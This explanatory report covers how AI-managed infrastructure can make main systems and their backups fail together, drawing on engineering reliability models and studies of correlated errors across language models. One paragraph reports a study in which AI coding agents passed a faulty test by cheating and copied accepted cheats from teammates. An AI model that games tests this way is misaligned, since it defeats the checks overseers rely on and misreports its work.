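# AI-managed infrastructure and the risk that backups fail together

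## What makes a backup independent

A backup is any second means of delivering a service when the usual one fails, such as a diesel generator for when a hospital loses grid power, a paper map for when an ambulance's navigation software fails, or a grain store for when daily deliveries stop. Operators of electricity grids, food logistics and emergency services now run much of their equipment through networked software and have begun to add artificial intelligence (AI) to it. This can make the main service more reliable, but it can also make the service and its backup depend on the same software, supplier or model, so that one fault, attack or misbehaving model disables both. To judge whether this risk justifies keeping some backups free of AI and off every network, we first need to define what makes a backup independent.

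### A hospital and its generators

A hospital draws its power from the grid and keeps diesel generators in case the grid fails. The generators are needed only then, so their record on normal days is a poor measure of their value. Their value depends on the conditional probability that they fail given that the grid has failed. If that probability is 1%, the hospital loses power in one grid failure out of a hundred, but if it is 50%, it loses power in half of all grid failures with the same generators.

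When Hurricane Sandy struck New York in October 2012, NYU Langone Medical Center and nearby Bellevue Hospital had generators on high floors, out of reach of a flood, but according to CBS News' *What caused generators to fail at NYC hospitals?* their fuel pumps and tanks were still in basements a block from the East River. The New York City Health Department's account says river water got into the safety circuits of NYU Langone's fuel pumps, shutting down the generators, and staff had to evacuate newborns from a ninth-floor intensive care unit that was itself warm and dry. ProPublica's *NYU's Backup System Undone by Key Part in Flooded Basement* instead attributes the failure to basement circuits that distributed the generators' power around the building. The hospital later told the trade magazine EC&M, in *Hurricane Sandy*, that only one of its eight generators had failed. The accounts differ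 on which part failed but agree that water was the cause. A working generator on a high floor is no help if water has reached other equipment it depends on.

Other hospitals besides NYU Langone had trouble with backup power during Sandy. *Hospital Emergency Preparedness and Response During Superstorm Sandy*, a report by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General, surveyed 174 hospitals in the disaster areas and found that 89% reported substantial challenges and 7% evacuated. Nearly half had electrical problems, and half of those that lost power had trouble with their backup generators, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hospitals struggled during Sandy, report says*. "Trouble" includes problems short of total failure, so 50% overstates the chance that a generator fails completely. Even so, the rate is much higher than the planning figure from the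 US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) would suggest, which assumes that a packaged diesel emergency generator is available 99.5% of the time.

Floods explain only part of that gap. Generators also break down while running. NREL's default mean time to failure for a generator is 1,100 hours. At a constant failure rate, that implies about a one-in-four chance that a generator will fail during a two-week outage. pv magazine's *Solar-plus-storage outperforms diesel in US military survival analysis* (2023) reports a similar NREL result, roughly 80% survival over 14 days. A fault can also go unnoticed for months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes in its safety glossary that a backup's failure may not show until someone tests it or the main system goes down.

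A backup can fail because it is unreliable itself or because whatever stopped the main system stops it too. Maintenance and testing help with a worn generator engine, but not with a fuel pump that sits below the flood line and fails in the same flood that cuts the main power.

### Ways of failing together

Two systems are independent when the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. The chance of losing both is then the product of their individual chances of failing. When the chance of losing both is higher than that product, engineers call this positive dependence. All the kinds of joint failure described below are forms of it.

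A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause disables two or more systems. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, split the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the property that exposes several items to the root cause at once. For a hospital in a flood, the water is the root cause and the low-lying site is the coupling factor. Their other examples of coupling factors include shared design, software, maintenance staff and procedures. A backup's designer can remove a coupling factor even when the root cause can't be prevented, for example by moving the hospital's pump to higher ground.

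A common-mode failure is a narrower kind of common-cause failure in which several supposedly separate systems fail in the same way because they share a component, design, supplier, setting or error. A storm that brings down power lines and floods a fuel pump causes a common-cause failure but not a common-mode one, because the lines and the pump fail in different ways.

Engineers do not use "common-cause failure" and "common-mode failure" consistently. The IAEA and Rausand and Lundteigen treat common-mode failure as a type of common-cause failure. But *Common Mode Failures*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, draws on an international standards document that requires only that different items fail in the same way, possibly from different causes. Sources also disagree about chains of failure. One industry standard in the IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure* excludes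 failures that are consequences of one another, while the IAEA lists an unintended cascading effect among its examples of a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen write that the field has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis. For judging backups, it makes sense to follow the IAEA on common-mode failure, because engineers can look for a shared cause and remove it. It also makes sense to follow the industry standard in keeping chains separate, because they need a different remedy.

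In a cascading failure, one system's failure causes the next to fail, even if the systems share no defect. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* describes how, during Winter Storm Uri in Texas in February 2021, failure spread from natural gas production to gas-fired power generation, then to the wider power system and the water system.

Two systems have a shared dependency when both need the same third thing, even while everything is working. If that third thing stops, the result is a common-cause failure. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, sort dependencies into physical (power, water, fuel), cyber (data and control signals), geographic (two assets on the same site) and logical (decisions about money and staff). They also warn about indirect dependencies. A backup generator may burn fuel from a depot whose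 pumps run on grid power, so it depends on the grid it is supposed to replace.

Three invented cases show how the terms divide things up:

- Two towns buy water-pump controllers from different dealers. Both controllers run the same firmware, and a calendar bug freezes both at midnight on 29 February. This is a common-mode failure. No cable connects the towns.
- A power cut outlasts the batteries on a county's mobile phone masts. The masts go silent and ambulance crews stop receiving calls. This is a cascading failure. Every mast worked as designed.
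- A supermarket warehouse and the charity food store that would replace it in an emergency both buy diesel for their lorries from one depot, and the depot burns down. This is a shared dependency turning into a common-cause failure.

The towns need different firmware, the county needs bigger batteries and the food store needs a second depot. None of these fixes would have helped in the other two cases, so somebody has to trace what happened before recommending one. Knowing that two services went down in the same hour is not enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade in infrastructure that relies on shared automated components.

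### Why ordinary days mislead

Two systems can be independent on ordinary days and still fail together in a disaster. Suppose a hospital's grid supply and its generator each have a 1% chance of failing on an ordinary day, independently of each other. The chance of losing both is 0.01%. Now suppose there is a flood one day in a thousand, and that each then has a 50% chance of failing, again independently. The chance of losing both on a flood day is 25%. Averaged over all days, the chance is about 0.035%, three and a half times the ordinary figure, and about 70% of the joint failures happen on flood days.

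An engineer who tested both supplies every week for a few years would probably never test on a flood day. The two supplies would look independent in the log, which would be accurate only for the days tested.

Experience of a milder disaster can mislead people in the same way. ProPublica reports that NYU officials did not worry about the predicted surge from Sandy, partly because Hurricane Irene had not flooded any part of the hospital a year earlier. The stress can also act gradually. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish shocks, which disable several items at once, from raised stress such as heat, humidity or vibration, which wears them down over time. A long heatwave that strains power lines and overheats the backup equipment would be an example of the slower kind.

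### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to put a number on shared failure. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and it is perhaps the most common approach across industries. It divides the failures of each unit into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from shared causes and strikes all the units at once. The rest, 1 − β, strikes each unit separately. If each of *n* identical units fails with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is roughly:

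P(all fail) ≈ ((1 − β) × *p*)ⁿ + β × *p*

If two supplies each fail 1% of the time and are fully independent (β = 0), the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If β is 10%, the chance that both fail separately is 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%, and the chance that a shared cause disables both is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the independent figure. Once one supply has failed, the chance that the other fails too, which is the conditional measure used for the hospital, is about 11%, compared with 1% if they were independent.

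With β at 10%, buying a third supply barely reduces the chance of joint failure, although it would cut that chance a hundredfold if the three supplies were independent.

| β | Two supplies both fail | Three supplies all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 0.010% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 5% | 0.059% | 0.050% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |

The shared part, β × *p*, stays the same however many identical units the hospital adds. With two supplies and a β of 10%, adding a third supply lowers the probability of joint failure by about 7%, while halving β lowers it by about 45%. Money spent on separating the two existing supplies therefore reduces the risk of joint failure much more than money spent on another copy. The supplies can be separated physically or through design diversity, which means building redundant systems in different ways so that they are less likely to share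 a defect.

A checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives β values of 1% to 10% for sensors and for the valves and switches that carry out commands, and 0.5% to 5% for the logic units between them. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, goes up to 30% for a system that scores worst on everything, and it gives the most weight to operating procedures, ahead of physical separation. Rausand and Lundteigen acknowledge that such numbers are uncertain. Engineers can estimate β from operating data, but the checklists rely on expert judgment, and critics of the IEC version find its questions ambiguous and its scores somewhat arbitrary. The IEC checklist also gives diversity a lot of credit, though some industries avoid diversity because mixed equipment is more complex and makes maintenance mistakes more likely.

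The model also assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit, which overstates the risk for a large and varied set of backups. Its original form covers identical units, which a national grid and a diesel engine are not. A single β can also understate the risk, because it averages over normal and extreme conditions, so a value estimated from routine operation will be too low for a flood. The model is best for seeing which changes help and roughly how much, and is poor at predicting the odds in a particular disaster.

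### Three levels of digitization

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. Its digitization has at least three levels, and each introduces different things that a main system and a backup can share.

The most basic arrangement is remote sensing and control. Instruments send readings to a control room, where a person still decides when to open a breaker or start a pump, and does so from a screen. Many sites come to share the same communications link, control-room software and passwords.

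In fixed automation, equipment follows rules that an engineer wrote. For example, a relay disconnects a line when the current passes a set limit, and a controller starts a pump when a tank runs low. The same input gives the same output, and another engineer can read and check the rules. But if a thousand devices have the same wrong setting, they will all act on it when the condition that triggers it arises.

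A service is AI-managed when it runs with learned models, which get their behavior from data rather than hand-written rules. A model may forecast tomorrow's electricity demand, recommend which generators to run, or send the command itself. When a model only makes a forecast, a person decides how to act on it, but this gives less protection if every operator in a region uses the same forecast.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, makes the same distinction between fixed logic and learned models. At the time, predictive models typically ran close to the equipment, and large language models ran in the business systems above it. Some industrial controllers already used small pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing loads. Some devices with built-in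 AI needed an internet connection to function, which matters a lot for a backup.

The guidance also describes the risks that learned models add to the older ones. Models drift, losing accuracy as conditions move away from their training data. Operators may be unable to tell why a model acted as it did, which slows recovery. Staff who rely on a model can lose the skill of running the equipment by hand. Actions also become more tightly coupled, which raises the risk of cascading failure. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to ensure that any AI-enabled process can revert to traditional automation or manual operation. Reverting is possible only if the older controls still work and someone still knows how to use them.

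Most past outages involve remote control or fixed automation, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. They can show whether a shared network, supplier or software update takes down a main system and its backup together, and how long people managed by hand. Those lessons also apply to learned models, which run on the same networks and arrive through the same updates. Old outages cannot show how often two learned models make the same mistake, or how a model behaves in conditions unlike its training data. The second gap matters because disasters create such conditions. Relying on old outages could therefore overstate or understate the risk from AI. For example, a model that has learned from many grids might handle unusual conditions better than a relay setting from thirty years ago, but a record of relay failures cannot settle whether it would.

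### The argument in five premises

A catastrophe fallback is a backup meant for disasters that disable normal services over a large area for weeks or longer. The argument for keeping such fallbacks disconnected, simple and manually operable runs as follows:

1. Backups get their value from independence.
2. AI management adds components that main systems and backups share.
3. Those components fail together often enough to matter.
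4. The everyday reliability that AI management brings does not compensate for the added joint failures.
5. Simple, disconnected fallbacks would work when called on.

Premise 1 is almost a matter of arithmetic, but it needs a qualification. A fully independent backup that fails 30% of the time is worse than one that has a β of 10% with the main system but fails in only 11% of the main system's failures. Whether it is worth making a backup more independent therefore depends on how much reliability it loses as a result.

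Premise 2 is plausible as a tendency. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) argues that the concentration of models and platforms in a few companies makes technical infrastructure more uniform, which exposes otherwise unconnected sectors to correlated failures. The paper supports this argument with a literature review and six illustrative interviews, but it does not measure the effect. A main system and its backup also don't automatically come to share technology, because a utility can put a learned model in charge of the main system and leave the backup unchanged.

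The beta-factor model shows how close the comparison in premise 4 can be. Suppose AI management halves the failure probability of each supply, from 1% to 0.5%, but raises β from 2% to 10%. The chance of losing both supplies then rises from about 0.030% to 0.052%. If β had risen only to 5%, that chance would have fallen slightly, to 0.027%. These figures are invented, but they show that the same technology can make joint failures more or less likely depending on β, which few operators measure. Even where joint failures do rise, someone still has to weigh a rare long blackout against many short ones.

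The hospital generators show why premise 5 needs scrutiny. A standalone diesel generator is about as simple and disconnected as modern backups get. Yet *Impact of Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability on Microgrids and Building-Tied Systems* estimates that generators tied to individual buildings have at most a 20% chance of keeping every building on a site powered through a two-week outage. Joining the generators into a microgrid, a small local network that lets them share the load, raises that chance to at least 93%, though it also introduces weaknesses that vary from site to site. Since connection improves the backup in this case, the argument has to distinguish between kinds of connection, because sharing a local cable is very different from sharing a supplier's cloud service.

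That leaves premise 3, which premise 4 also depends on. Estimating β for a pair of learned models requires giving both models the same inputs and counting how often they go wrong together, because a checklist for sensors and valves can't provide the value.

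## Whether different AI systems make the same mistakes

An operator who worries that a learned model will fail can buy a second model from another company as a backup. How much this helps depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. Software engineers asked the same question about ordinary programs decades ago, and researchers have since repeated their best-known experiment with AI.

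### Programs written to one specification

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. If each program fails rarely and independently, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of programs.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. In a follow-up, the same team found that a few kinds of fault, mostly in particular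 geometric calculations, caused most of the shared failures.

Eckhardt and Lee supplied the theory, which Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, restates for AI. Some inputs are harder than others for everybody. If a(x) and b(x) are the chances that two programs fail on input x, then over all inputs:

P(both fail) = mean of a × mean of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when the inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on 10% of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together on 0.0001% of inputs. The actual rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or 0.01%, which is a hundred times higher, even if the programmers worked separately. The calculation is the same as in the flood example,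 with hard inputs in place of flood days. A shared specification makes joint failures more likely still, because an ambiguous sentence can lead everyone who works from it to the same misreading.

The covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller showed that if teams deliberately use different methods, and each method is strong where the other is weak, their systems could in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

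### The experiment repeated with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) replaced the students with AI coding agents, in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code. It kept the original specification, the 200-case entry test and the million random inputs. Five agent systems ran 23 models between them, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test.

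Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. The average was 387 failures per million inputs, and the worst program failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Judging from the published failure counts, the worst program alone accounts for roughly three-quarters of those expected coincidences, so the comparison understates the overlap. The Pascal programs had 419 coincident failures, compared with an expected 2.7.

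Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Two of the specification's fifteen conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which is too big when the triangle they form has an angle wider than 90 degrees. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages. Ron and colleagues could compare 158 pairs of flawed programs from different agents, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

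Redundancy still helped a good deal. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote within each. The mean fell from 387 failures per million for single programs to 131 for groups, and 11,844 of the groups (68%) never failed. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. They conclude that N-version programming with agents is a useful engineering strategy, and the results support that conclusion for an operator choosing between one untried program and three.

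A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, shows how much of the possible benefit of voting was lost. If three programs each fail independently with the average probability *p* = 0.000387, at least two of them will fail together with probability of about 3*p*², or on about 0.45 of every million inputs. Using each program's own failure rate instead of the average lowers this to about 0.31. Actual voting therefore left about 300 to 400 times as many failures as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

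Voting worked mainly in groups with at least two flawless programs, which will always outvote a flawed one. These made up 10,296 of the 11,844 groups that never failed. In each of the remaining 7,000 groups in the study, at least two programs had faults. Only 22% of those groups never failed, and the rest averaged about 416 failures per million, slightly more than a single program. Voting masked faults found in only one program but did almost nothing about the shared fault. Using only programs from OpenAI's Codex agent would also have worked, since none of the 11 that passed the entry test ever failed, but nobody could have known this from the entry test.

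That study used only one specification, but a second study found a similar pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 contest problems. Voting among three programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the reliability gain expected if the programs failed independently, compared with 27% when all three came from one model. The share of program pairs that failed together significantly more often than chance rose from 66% on ordinary inputs to 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This matters for backups because they have to work in conditions at the edge of what their designers planned for.

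### Wrong answers that different models share

Coding tests cover the software that models write. An AI-managed service may also rely directly on a model's judgment, so it also matters whether different models get the same questions wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from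 different companies, which suggests that buying the two best models is a poor way to get two that make different mistakes.

More recent tests also find this pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

These percentages cover only cases in which both models are wrong, so they don't measure how often that happens. They matter when a utility uses one model to check another, because a disagreement alerts the staff to a problem, while two identical wrong answers look like confirmation.

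### The effective number of voters

To see how much a group of models gains from its size, researchers use the correlation between their errors, written ρ (rho). It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the models always err together. If *N* errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*. Independent errors would give σ² / *N*. Setting the first expression equal to the variance of a smaller, independent group gives the size of that group:

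effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.68, ten voters are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent voters. Adding more voters hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent voters can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5.

The 0.68 figure, from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), is the correlation between copies of the same model. The study tested four small open models, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM families, on questions that play on common misconceptions. Between different families the correlation was 0.40, so ten voters were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Part of the correlation among copies came from preference optimization, a late training step that steers a model toward the answers people prefer. In one family of 8-billion-parameter models, that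 step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

The correlation is higher in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions about real events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from defining error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answer 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because only the outcome varies. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the models share particular misjudgments, although it shows that averaging their forecasts would cancel little error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating quantities rather than predicting yes-or-no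 outcomes. Their errors correlated at 0.59, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

Many of these models are small or old, but errors also overlapped in a test that included stronger ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the logical relation between pairs of sentences. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

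*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) covers the most recent models in these comparisons, 67 that were available in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a faulty answer key would look the same as a shared error. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of a subset of 52 models was right. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions, every model was wrong on 10 of them. With four options, some model in a large group is likely to pick the right one by luck, but a system forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand has no list of options to choose from.

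Chen also found that the correlation between pairs of models underestimates how often all of them fail together. It predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the actual rate. All the models fail on the same few problems, which set a minimum rate of joint failure that adding models cannot lower, like the shared part in the beta-factor model. The effective number is therefore a fair guide to a group's average error, but it underestimates how often the whole group fails.

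| Source | Models compared | Task | Error correlation between different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Forecasting events | 0.77 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 15 small models | Estimating quantities | 0.59 |
| Begin and colleagues | Four small open models | Common misconceptions | 0.40 |
| Kohli | Nine models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Relations between sentences | 0.39 |
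| Chen | 15 models, up to Claude Opus 4.8 | Mixed and hard exam questions | 0.38 to 0.46 across families |

These correlations translate into the β of the beta-factor model. If two models are each wrong with probability *p*, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong equals *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), which is close to ρ when errors are rare. A correlation of 0.4 would therefore correspond to a β of about 40%, four times the maximum that IEC 61508 gives for sensors. The comparison is loose because ρ was measured on difficult questions that models often get wrong, and it could be higher or lower for rare failures in routine work.

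### What a second maker adds

Buying from a second company does reduce the correlation. The question is how much that is worth compared with simply buying a better model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. For two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, this happens with probability:

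*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

One study tested 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

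Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both are wrong in 9.8% of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. An operator who accepts a less accurate second model for variety can therefore easily end up with more joint errors.

Voting has the same weakness when the models differ in quality. In the test of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted the models that were right.

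Operators may be able to reduce shared mistakes by choosing models based on measured behavior. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, scored how differently 38 models write by measuring how well a standard compression program could compress their answers together. Groups of five with high diversity scores gave about one in ten fewer wrong answers under majority vote than other groups of similar ability. Some pairs may be much more independent than the averages suggest. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, compared with 0.90 for a cluster of weaker models. The sample is small, and the result seems to conflict with the finding by Kim and colleagues that better models share more errors. It is still a good reason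 for operators to test the actual pair they intend to install.

Using two different AI models is worthwhile when the second is about as good as the first, but their mistakes are still far from independent.

### Whether hard questions explain the agreement

Models may fail together only because some questions are hard. Two students who have never met can both miss the hardest question in an exam without sharing a flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises this objection to the leaderboard results. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the paper that reported those results.

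A reanalysis of the two leaderboards used a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score. Agreement between models counts as excessive only if it exceeds what these scores predict. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than the scores predicted.

Because the difficulty scores come from the same models, a blind spot shared by every model would be recorded as a hard question, not as a shared error. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. They therefore draw no conclusion about whether the models in the Helm data share errors. They do conclude that there is some shared error in the Hugging Face data, because the models fell into two clusters that matched who had built them and how, and differences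 in subject knowledge did not explain the clusters.

Kohli's test partly avoids this problem by using disagreement among people to measure how hard each item was, since 100 annotators had labeled each one. The panel of nine models was 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if the models' errors were independent, and human difficulty explained only 7% of that gap. Finer measures and other datasets raised the share to as much as a third. Questions that people find easy can still be hard for every language model, though such questions are close to what is meant by a shared blind spot.

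Much of this dispute doesn't matter to someone relying on a backup. If the main model and its backup both fail during an ice storm, the lights go out whether the cause was a shared bug or the difficulty of predicting ice storms. Eckhardt and Lee argue that when the same situations are hard for both systems, their failures are not independent. The cause does affect the remedy, however. If the models share a quirk of training, a backup from a second maker may help. If the situation itself is hard to learn from data, the backup needs to be a system that has difficulty with different situations or one that doesn't have to predict at all.

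### One model, one host, one message

The studies so far all compare different models, but operators may be using the same one. Kleinberg and Raghavan gave this problem its usual name, algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) summarizes how a shared decision rule can look like the best choice to each organization separately and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, because its failures coincide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes reliance on a few general-purpose models as a source of single points of failure, since a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it.

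Shared hosting is a separate weakness. Two models with unrelated errors will stop together if both run in one data center that loses power. Running two copies of one model on separate local computers lets each keep running when the other goes down, but the copies will make identical mistakes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, lists common models and shared cloud services as distinct exposures. An outage is obvious, so staff know to switch to the backup, provided that it runs somewhere else, but a shared error can pass unnoticed while both systems appear to be working. The correlations in the table measure only shared errors, so a full estimate of β would have to add the hosting risk.

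A third way for agents to end up making the same mistakes is by reading one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. When the team's shared record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, against 2% of the others. The behavior varied greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating that spreads from agent to agent is closer to a cascading failure than to a common-mode one. A backup agent that works from the main agent's log could copy the main agent's mistakes, although Vaid tested only programming tasks.

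### Forecasting and control models in infrastructure

None of these experiments tested a model that predicts electricity demand, routes food deliveries or opens a valve. Such models are usually smaller than language models and learn from measurements instead of text from the internet, so the correlations above may not apply to them. Some of the causes do not apply either. A demand forecaster, for example, has not gone through preference optimization. Forecasters that two utilities each train on their own customers' data may also share fewer errors than two chatbots do.

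The argument about shared difficulty does carry over to infrastructure, because it concerns inputs and failure rates and doesn't depend on language. A result about training data also carries over. Cohen and colleagues show that if a rare kind of case is missing from a dataset, every model trained on that dataset may get it wrong. Suppose one day in a thousand brings a type of storm that changes how a grid behaves, and the training record covers 1,000 days. If such days occur at random, the chance that the record contains none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 days of records. Adding a second model trained on the same 1,000 days wouldn't fill the gap, but adding one trained on records of a different grid's storms might.

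Two demand models trained on separate data can still make the same mistakes if they share an input. If both use the same weather forecast, for example, both will be wrong when that forecast is wrong.

An operator who tries to measure the overlap can also underestimate it. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, a common method for making predictions from tables of data, to predict people's incomes. When the forests were compared only with each other, their errors seemed to have no excess correlation. The correlation appeared once the comparison included other types of model. Until then, the method had attributed the forests' shared errors to people whose incomes were hard for any model to predict. A utility that compares three similar forecasting models only with one another could make the same mistake.

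Infrastructure has an advantage over most of the tasks in these studies because operators can soon check a model's answer against physical measurements. Meters show within hours whether a demand forecast was wrong. A fixed rule can also block a command that would overload a line, even if the models all approve it. Ghanem argues that, for the kinds of fault they cover, fixed checks like this do not share the blind spots of learned models, though they do nothing about other kinds. A person can also be an independent check, but only if they form a view before seeing the model's answer.

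Until someone measures β for pairs of models that run real equipment, a cautious planner would assume a value in the tens of percent for two learned models trained on similar records. A lower value is probably reasonable when a learned model is backed up by a fixed rule or a trained operator, as long as the backup does not depend on the model's output.

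## Whether automation prevents more harm than it adds

Even when β is high, automation could leave a utility's customers better off if it prevents enough ordinary outages to outweigh an occasional joint failure. Good control software may also prevent some of the large failures. Premise 4 of the argument for disconnected fallbacks is that the everyday gains are too small to outweigh the losses, so testing it requires measuring both on the same scale.

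### What automation saves

When a tree falls on a local power line, a repair crew traditionally has to find the damage while everyone on the line waits. Fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) speeds this up. Sensors locate the damaged stretch, software opens the switches on either side of it, and another switch connects the undamaged stretch beyond the damage to a neighboring line. This usually takes less than a minute, but can take five minutes or more if a control-room operator has to approve it.

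The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) examined 266 FLISR operations at five utilities over one year. It estimates that FLISR spared about 270,000 customers an interruption of more than five minutes and saved customers 38 million minutes without power. The detailed data give lower totals, about 208,000 customers and 18 million minutes. In those data, customers would have spent only 35.8 million minutes without power if FLISR had not been used, so the 38 million saved can't come from the same set of outages. The detailed data also show that FLISR reduced the number of customers interrupted by 45% and the minutes without power by 51%, an average saving of about 39 minutes for each customer who would have lost power without it.

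Fully automatic switching reduced the number of customers interrupted by 55%, compared with 35% when an operator had to approve each step. Much of that gap arises because the industry counts an outage as sustained only after five minutes, about as long as an approval takes. The gap was much smaller for minutes of interruption, which fell by 53% with automatic switching and 47% with operator approval. The two groups covered different utilities and lines, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that requiring operator approval for this particular job gives up little of the benefit.

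These gains are probably larger than an average line would get, because utilities such as Pepco Holdings put the equipment on their worst-performing lines first. Most of the faults were also routine, with trees causing a quarter of them. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, expects automated restoration to help in both minor and major storms as well.

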